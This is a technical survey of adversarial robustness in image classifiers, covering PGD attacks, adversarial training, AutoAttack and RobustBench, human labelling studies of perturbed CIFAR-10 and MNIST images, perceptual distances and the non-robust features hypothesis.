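# Adversarial robustness, human perception and training data

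## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied the effect most in image classifiers, which are neural networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then returns a different label, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave what became the standard illustration. Shifting the values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store made the image classifier GoogLeNet label it a gibbon.

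Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point to earlier work on email spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. They also found that an image built to fool one network often fools others with a different design or different training data, which researchers now call transfer.

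*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons besides security to study adversarial examples. First, deliberate attacks expose failures too rare for random testing to find reliably. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Second, the errors show a difference between machines and people, since an attacker can often reduce a network's accuracy from better than human to the level of random guessing. The competing accounts of robustness try to explain this difference.

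Most of the experiments use one of these image collections:

- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs, in the usual version from 1,000 classes.
- MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### The broad and the narrow definition

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses human judgement as the standard for whether a model's answer is wrong. It defines a human labelling oracle, O, which returns the label that people would give any possible input, or a "garbage class" where people would find nothing to label. In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input x\* that an attacker constructs so that f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*), where f is the model. This definition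 does not limit how much the attacker can change an input.

The narrow definition leaves the oracle out. Take an image x that the model labels correctly. An altered image x\* is adversarial if it meets two conditions:

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two images into a single number. The ℓp norms are a family of such rules. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values differ. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. All images within the budget form a "ball" around the original, which is box-shaped under the ℓ∞ norm.

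Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the standard for CIFAR-10, therefore lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. MNIST's is far larger, at 0.3, because the digits are close to pure black and white and people can still read them with a lot of grey added. Sensible budgets have an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

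Researchers adopted the narrow definition mainly because the human oracle consists of people and can't be computed. An attack algorithm tries many candidate images for every success, and under the broad definition someone would have to look at each one. Under the narrow definition, a computer can subtract the original image from the candidate instead. Carlini and colleagues stress that this definition also makes claims of robustness easy to refute, because anyone can disprove a claim about an image by producing a misclassified image inside the ball around it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the norm as a proxy for visual similarity that let researchers compare methods by number. They contrast this with language models, where "harmful output" has no such boundary and, in their view, progress is harder to define and measure. This is partly why most of the evidence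 on robustness comes from image classifiers.

This convenient test assumes that every image in the ball still shows people what the original showed. For some images that assumption is false, and the score no longer measures agreement with people. The test also leaves out some realistic attacks. An attacker can rotate a picture or paint over a road sign, and no small ℓ∞ ball contains those changes. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they defend the narrow setting because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it too.

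The norm and budget are part of a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they know and what they want. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label (a "targeted" attack). In a white-box setting the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while in a black-box setting they can only send inputs and observe outputs. Robustness research mostly assumes the white-box case, following a principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

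### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes could matter with the simplest classifier there is, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 values in all. Suppose the classifier computes the score

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i$$

and answers "dog" if the score is above zero and "cat" if it is below. An attacker who wants to raise the score should add ε to every value with a positive weight and subtract ε from every value with a negative one. No other change within the budget does better. The score then rises by

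$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{3072} |w_i|$$

With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, and weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, the score rises by 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Each of the 3,072 values contributes only about 0.0003. A cat image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.46, so the classifier labels it "dog".

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the attacker's. A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy sensor noise and still fail under attack. If the average weight size stays the same, the shift an attacker can achieve also grows in proportion to the number of input values, even though the maximum change to each value stays the same.

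The effect is easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of images attacked in this way with a budget of 0.25.

This explanation is weaker for deep networks, which do not compute linear scores. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough near a given image for the same arithmetic to apply. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim directly by counting the bends along a line from an image to its attacked version. There were more bends in the attack direction than in a random direction, and the two images lay on different pieces. This is good evidence against local linearity as the explanation for why deep networks fail. The linear example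 still shows that failure doesn't require an exotic mechanism, because changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score when they are coordinated across thousands of inputs.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker can use a deep network's gradient to find which way to change each pixel. Training a network means computing its loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label, and adjusting the weights to lower it. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

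Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single jump of size ε, the fast gradient sign method. On a linear model the jump is the best possible attack. On a deep network it is a rough approximation, because the gradient at the starting point may mislead a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
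2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. Pull back any value that now lies more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2 with the new image, for a set number of rounds.

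In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and Π for the projection onto the ball:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Eight steps are enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the remaining two allow a little change of direction.

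PGD may not find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever one is near. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at different images but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for the networks they trained, but it is a poor guide to defences that mask their gradients.

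### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues folded attack and defence into one objective with two layers. The inner layer is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most for an image x with label y. Call the result the worst-case loss, W:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

S is the set of permitted changes, such as the ℓ∞ ball with budget 8/255. The outer layer is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep W low on average:

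$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; W(\theta, x, y)$$

The expectation 𝔼 averages over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D. If the loss were nearly zero, no permitted attack could succeed.

Adversarial training approximates this objective. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels.

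How robust a network becomes depends on the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on a mixture of ordinary images and one-step attacks, and its error on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise instead still erred on 86% to 90% of the attacked images. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, a network trained on one-step attacks can overfit to the narrow set of images they produce, and such networks had no robustness against PGD. They also found that network size matters: when trained against PGD, their smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks learned the ordinary task without difficulty.

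Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary training step computes one gradient, while a step with a ten-step attack computes ten to build the attacked image and then one to update the weights. The attack gradients take somewhat less computation because they skip the calculation for the weights, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the total at nine times the computation of ordinary training. This probably helps explain why so much of this research still uses images of 32 by 32 pixels.

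Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) later compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found a similar average loss of 7.9 percentage points.

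### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change individually, because with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to roughly 10^3,780 images around a single original. Some exact methods avoid checking each image, but they do not scale to large networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no one knows an efficient general method) even for networks with a single layer.

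In practice researchers run an attack and count the survivors. That count is an upper bound on the true figure. When the attack succeeds on an image, the failure is proven. When it does not succeed, an adversarial example may still exist that a better attack would have found. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues shows how far the choice of attack can move the number. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same each time. (Certification methods approach from the other side and prove that no attack can succeed on certain images. Their lower bounds often fall far below the true value.)

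A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is, and the people who propose a defence usually choose the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes much of that choice with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these raises the usual training loss, and the other raises a ratio of class scores that still gives a useful gradient when the network is so confident that the usual gradient shrinks to zero. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

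Combining the four attacks helps on difficult cases. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB found no adversarial examples for one defended CIFAR-10 model, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%. The two forms of PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. The defense's original paper had reported 52.4%.

That model was an extreme case of a general pattern. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models from published defences and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 of the models. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while another defence fell from 31.4% to zero. Robustness figures that predate this kind of testing, or come from a single attack, deserve suspicion.

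RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed budgets. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves, mark models that used extra training data, and lower a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack against it. They also invite adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence, because developers can train models against a fixed set of attacks. Models are ineligible if their gradients are zero almost everywhere, if they behave randomly, or if they run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. These rules make scores comparable but exclude some approaches, so the top-ranked model is the best only among eligible ones.

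### Three claims about what robustness depends on

Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard, and the best had a robust accuracy of about 75%. Rando and colleagues call this a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. There are three groups of explanations for the shortfall, each concerning a different symbol in the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

The choice of S, the set of allowed perturbations, depends on human perception. One view is that a norm approximates human perception poorly, so the norm ball includes changes that people notice and excludes changes that they would ignore. If so, robustness depends on how people perceive the same inputs. Researchers can test this claim by showing people attacked images and recording the labels they give. If people give nearly every attacked image its original label, misjudged perturbation budgets cannot explain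 much of the shortfall in robust accuracy.

Another view attributes adversarial vulnerability to the function that the weights θ define. A network can reach high clean accuracy by relying on patterns that people do not use, or by dividing the space of images into awkwardly shaped regions, and either would make it vulnerable to small changes. Experiments that test this view keep the training images and the budget fixed, change the architecture or the training method, and examine what the network's answers depend on. The view would be much weaker if robust and fragile networks relied on the same patterns.

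A network is trained on only a finite sample from the distribution D, and the remaining claim is that current samples are too small or too low in quality to determine a robust classifier. The experiment to test this holds the network and the attack fixed and varies the number and quality of the training images. If robustness levelled off far below human performance as data was added, that would show that more data of the same kind is not enough.

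These claims are compatible. Extra data might work by changing which patterns a network learns. Some measured failures might come from images that people would also relabel, and the rest from model errors. Bartoldson and colleagues found that model size, data quantity and data quality all affected robustness, and that some attacked images no longer fitted their labels. An experiment that supports one claim therefore counts against another only if it holds the other factor fixed.

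## The view that the allowed changes do not match what people see

One view is that part of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from how robustness is measured, because people would give some images inside the norm ball a different label from the original image. Tramèr and colleagues set out the theory behind this view and tested it on handwritten digits. Bartoldson and colleagues later measured how much such images affect the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

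### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

A network can disagree with people about an altered image in two ways. In a sensitivity error, people still give the image its old label but the network switches to another. In an invariance error, people switch and the network does not. Formally, take an image x that the network labels correctly. An altered image x\* produces an invariance error if

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

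where O is the human oracle, and if people see another class in x\* rather than garbage. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly invariant networks still answer "3". The definition needs the budget. Without it, an attacker could pick any ordinary 3 that the network misreads as an 8 and present it as an altered 8.

Standard robustness tests count only sensitivity errors, so a network that calls the new 5 a "3" gets credit for resisting the attack.

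### Why no single budget removes both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if every image that people label like x is closer to x than every image that they label differently:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad\text{whenever}\quad O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \neq O(x)$$

Pixel norms fail this condition. The researchers pasted a pineapple over the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. When they instead added random noise with the same norm to the original photograph, it still showed a goldfinch.

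Suppose a developer trains a network to give one label to the whole ball around the goldfinch. If the budget is below 19, the noisy goldfinch lies outside the ball and the network may misclassify it, a sensitivity error. If the budget is 19 or more, the pineapple lies inside the ball and the network labels it a goldfinch, an invariance error. The same argument applies to any image x where the distance and the oracle are misaligned. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that makes people assign it a new class. Misalignment means that some image further than ε\*(x) from x still has the old label. A budget up to ε\*(x) leaves that image outside the ball, where the network may misclassify it, and a larger budget forces the network to keep the old label after a real change of class.

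The threshold ε\* also varies between images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared attacked images with different levels of contrast. Low-contrast images began to look like another class at budgets where high-contrast images still looked like their own. A single budget for a whole dataset is therefore too large for some images and too small for others.

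Tramèr and colleagues proved a lemma that limits how easily a better distance could fix this mismatch. It shows that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people. The short proof shows how to construct each from the other.

- Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They keep one labelled example of each class, ten images for CIFAR-10. To classify a new picture, they measure its distance to each of the ten and return the label of the nearest. Alignment guarantees that the example from the picture's own class is the nearest, so the answer is always right.
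- Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. They set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

The lemma applies to a distance that gets every comparison right. Finding a ball that contains no relabelled images is much easier, because any small enough budget will give one. But such a ball leaves out many altered images that people would still read correctly, and a network can fail on all of them without lowering its score.

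### Tests on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks had become robust within large balls. Their automated attack, which uses no network, takes a digit and searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For the ℓ∞ norm, it then blends the original towards that digit as far as the limit on changes allows. For the ℓ0 norm, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only the clusters that seem necessary to change the class. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

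Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Attack | Budget | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |
| Automated, ℓ0 | about 26 pixels on average | 55% |

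Even the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can turn at least a fifth of the digits into something else. The gap between 37% and 88% at a budget of 0.4 shows that the automated attack misses most of the relabelled images that exist, so its figures are lower bounds.

Robust networks did worse on these images than ordinary ones. An undefended network agreed with people's new labels on 33% of the images relabelled at a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. These percentages come from small samples, but a second experiment supports them. Across networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people on the relabelled images fell as the training budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 made more invariance errors than an undefended one. A small budget may therefore not be safe, because the learned invariance extends beyond the range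 of changes used in training. Ordinary robustness extends much less far. A network trained at 0.3 labelled 92% of images correctly under a PGD attack of that size, but 7% under an attack of 0.4.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a defence with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change within a budget of 0.4 can alter the network's correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on their 100 automated examples at that budget, and it gave the original label for 96% of them. It agreed with people on only about 60% (their paper gives 60% in the introduction and 63% in the detailed results). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the stability it guarantees causes the failure, because the network keeps its original answer even when a change leads people to label the image differently.

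Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a network keeps its high clean accuracy because MNIST is so uniform. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the disputed images never appear in training or testing. In such data, crude patterns predict the label and are very hard to disturb. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though it would be of little use for handwriting in general. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

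MNIST is an extreme case because its budget is so large. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues could cite only earlier findings that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Both are at least three times the standard budget of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues assumed in 2022 that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible. If that were true, a mismatch between the allowed changes and what people see could not explain any of the shortfall on the main benchmark.

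### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the assumption on their own best network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and so failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images, choosing one of the ten classes each time and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

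The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. They classed 39% of the invalid images as deceptive, meaning most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. In these images, the attack had added recognisable features of another animal or vehicle. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

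They then proposed to drop the invalid images from the benchmark. The network's successes stay the same and the total shrinks by 727:

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000} = 73.71\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%$$

The invalid images make up 28% of the failures. In the other 1,902, at least some raters could still see the original class, so most of the shortfall remains after the correction.

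The study also estimates how well people would do on the benchmark. The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. Adding the 7,371 images that the network got right, on the assumption that people would get all of them right too, gives

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%$$

With the invalid images removed, the same calculation gives 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 90.46% is close to the ceiling their scaling laws predict for networks, and they take this as a sign that perfect scores on this benchmark are impossible.

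### How far the human estimate can be trusted

All three people were members of the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well, and they knew from the web page they used that the images they were guessing were perturbed. Forty people took part in the MNIST study, so its labels better approximate what people in general see. GPT-4's vote could only help to make an image valid, so leaving it out would have raised the count of invalid images or left it unchanged.

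Nobody labelled attacked versions of the other 7,371 images. If people misread just 2% of them, the estimate would fall from 90.46% to about 89%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe their human figures as upper bounds. They add that the figures do not show how well people would do on images altered to fool people, because the attack was aimed at the network.

The attack caused only some of the raters' errors. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. They misread between 11% and 15% of the unaltered versions, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points or a proportion. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, so 632 of its 2,629 failures were images it already got wrong without the attack. Roughly six of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100% come from the attack, and the rest come from small,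 unclear photographs. The validity rule considers only the attacked versions, so some of the 727 invalid images may have been unreadable before the attack.

Dropping the invalid images may also overstate the network's accuracy. For each of these 727 photographs, AutoAttack found one image in the ball that people would relabel, but nobody searched the same ball for an image that fools the network while people still see the original class. If such an image exists for all 727, the network's accuracy on label-preserving attacks is the original 73.71%. If none exists for any of them, it is 8,098 out of 10,000, or 80.98%. The revised score of 79.49% is near the top of that range. It also leaves out invariance errors, because AutoAttack searches for images that change the network's answer and the study examined only those that did.

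The number of invalid images depends on the network under attack. Addepalli and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which one strong feature determines the human label and many weak features correlate with it. An attack on an ordinary network exploits the weak features, so people see no change of class. A robust network relies on the strong feature, so the attacker has to alter the same feature that people use. Their pictures of attacked CIFAR-10 images fit this account, as do laboratory studies of people that Bartoldson and colleagues cite. The count of 727 therefore describes AutoAttack's effect on one very robust network. A weaker network would probably fail more often but on fewer invalid images, and a list of invalid images compiled for one network can't safely be used to correct another's score. The estimate of 90.46% would also change with the network, so its match with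 the scaling laws is weaker evidence than it first appears. As networks become more robust, invalid images are likely to make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

### Learned perceptual distances

Several groups have tried to replace the pixel norm with a distance closer to human vision. The best-known candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It passes both images through an image classifier and compares the activity inside the network rather than the pixels. If φ(x) is the list of all the internal activations for image x, after rescaling each layer, the distance is

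$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define a new ball, which contains every image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. They built attacks that search the ball and trained networks against them. To compare LPIPS with human perception, they showed online workers pairs of images for one second each, with a short blank screen in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

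The correlation is high partly because it compares averages for whole attacks rather than single images. It also concerns a different question from the one Tramèr and colleagues raised, because the workers said whether they could see a change, not what the picture showed. A change that nobody can see cannot alter the label, so a ball of invisible changes should contain no invalid images. But such a ball excludes visible attacks that don't change the class, such as a sticker on a road sign.

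Training in the LPIPS ball made networks robust to a wider range of attacks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as a success only if the network withstood five attacks, including pixel changes, small spatial distortions and recolouring. Their network reached 32.5%, against 12.3% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training, although it had not been trained on any of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, their most broadly robust network was less accurate than an ℓ∞-trained one, both on clean images (71.6% against 86.8%) and under standard ℓ∞ attacks (28.7% against 49.0%). Their strongest LPIPS attack cut its accuracy to 9.8%. Networks thus look less robust under LPIPS, which is closer to human perception, than under the ℓ∞ norm. Pixel norms therefore err in both directions, and correcting them need not shrink the gap between networks and people.

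A distance that relies on a neural network can itself be vulnerable to attack. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on image triplets for which people had judged which of two images looks more like a reference image. DreamSim, a leading perceptual distance, matched people's judgments on 96.2% of unaltered triplets in the NIGHTS collection. When an attacker changed the reference image by up to 4/255, this fell to 0.5%.

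The researchers then applied adversarial training to CLIP, a type of network that places images and captions in a common numerical space. The best version without further tuning on human judgements matched those judgements on 92.3% of unaltered triplets and 81.9% of attacked ones, compared with 87.2% and 0% for the original CLIP network. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy on unaltered images instead of lowering it. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses patterns that carry no meaning for people, which would also explain the better match with human judgements. On BAPPS, a collection of small distorted image patches, the same network reached 74.1% on unaltered triplets but only 26.8% under attack. The researchers also trained and tested the metric's robustness within pixel-norm balls, so the metric proposed to replace the pixel norm still depends on it.

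### Training that allows for changed labels

Addepalli and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ ball but changed what the network learns inside it. They divide the ball around an image x into an oracle-invariant set, where people keep the original label, and an oracle-sensitive set, where they do not. Ordinary adversarial training uses the original label for both. At a budget of 16/255, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer, yet the network is still trained to label it "frog". This conflict appears to reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 81.12% to 64.93% for a standard CIFAR-10 network when the training budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

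Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, proceeds as usual up to a budget of 12/255. Beyond that it alternates between two kinds of step:

1. To produce images that people would still label correctly, the attack raises the network's loss while keeping the LPIPS distance to the original small. The network learns to give these images the same answer as the original.
2. To produce images that people might relabel, the attack raises the loss with no such restraint. The target is then a blend of the network's answer for the original and its answer for a heavily attacked version, so a frog that is turning into a deer may count as partly a deer.

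On CIFAR-10, the method reached 58.04% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, against 56.17% for the strongest earlier method that used no extra data, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85.3%. At 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31% under two gradient-free attacks, which tend not to change the label a person would give. When the researchers removed both special steps from a smaller network, its accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, but its clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%. This would be expected if some of the attacked images really do change class, because a network that ignores the change can score higher under attack but becomes worse at telling classes apart.

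This training used LPIPS and the network's own predictions in place of the oracle, without any person labelling images. LPIPS could separate the oracle-invariant images from the oracle-sensitive ones when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not when computed with AlexNet, even though the AlexNet version had tracked the visibility of changes well for Laidlaw and colleagues. Robust networks are still imperfect substitutes for people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) tested 17 models from RobustBench on images designed to make other models disagree. The models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

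The lemma explains why each repair brings back a version of the original problem. A perfectly aligned distance would make the robust classifier unnecessary, because the distance and ten labelled examples would be enough to classify images. Any distance that researchers can build will be wrong about some images, and an attacker can search for those. A robustness score based on such a distance partly measures how far two networks agree. The lemma does not rule out useful approximations, and human similarity judgements can supply information that class labels lack. But it does imply that distances are unlikely to improve much faster than recognition.

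Researchers can ask people about a sample of the attacked images instead of using a formula. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports such a check for an attack that lays geometric patterns over photographs. Six participants labelled 25 images at each level of difficulty and scored above 93% at every level, so people could still recognise the classes. For gradient attacks, researchers would have to repeat the check for each new network, because the attack produces different images for each one.

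## The view that models rely on features people do not use

In most failures of the robust network that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, at least some people could still see the original class, so the explanation has to involve what the network learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks learn patterns that predict the label on new images but that people neither see nor use. An attacker who reverses such a pattern changes the network's answer without altering the features people use.

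### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They consider two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some ρ above zero

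$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

A useful feature is robust if some correlation survives the worst change in the permitted set S, meaning that for some γ above zero

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.1 in dogs and −0.1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class. Ear shape averages +2 in dogs and −2 in cats, with a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, the texture's correlation with the label is 0.98 and ear shape's is 0.89, so the texture predicts the label better. If an attacker can move either measurement by 0.2, ear shape's correlation falls to 0.80 and the texture's falls to −0.98.

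Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which does not distinguish a tail or an ear from an equally predictive texture, so a network will use both. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the texture because the attack reverses its association with the label at every step. The same feature can be robust under one choice of S, the set of allowed perturbations, and non-robust under another. People choose S, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

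The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a robust feature with a fragile, useless component added to it would meet the definition. They base their case on two experiments that change the training images but not the training method.

### Training on relabelled attacks

One experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves carry information about the classes. For CIFAR-10 it ran as follows:

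1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Run PGD to find a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 that makes the network answer with the target class. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, such a change shifts each by a little over 2/255.
4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

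The altered images look like the originals, so the labels look wrong to a person. In one version of the set, the researchers chose each target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every dog "frog" and every cat "deer". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish.

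| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% or 11%. The next-class result, 43.7%, is lower but is stronger evidence, because everything a person can see in that set points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs frogs and score close to zero, so the 43.7% has to come from the perturbations.

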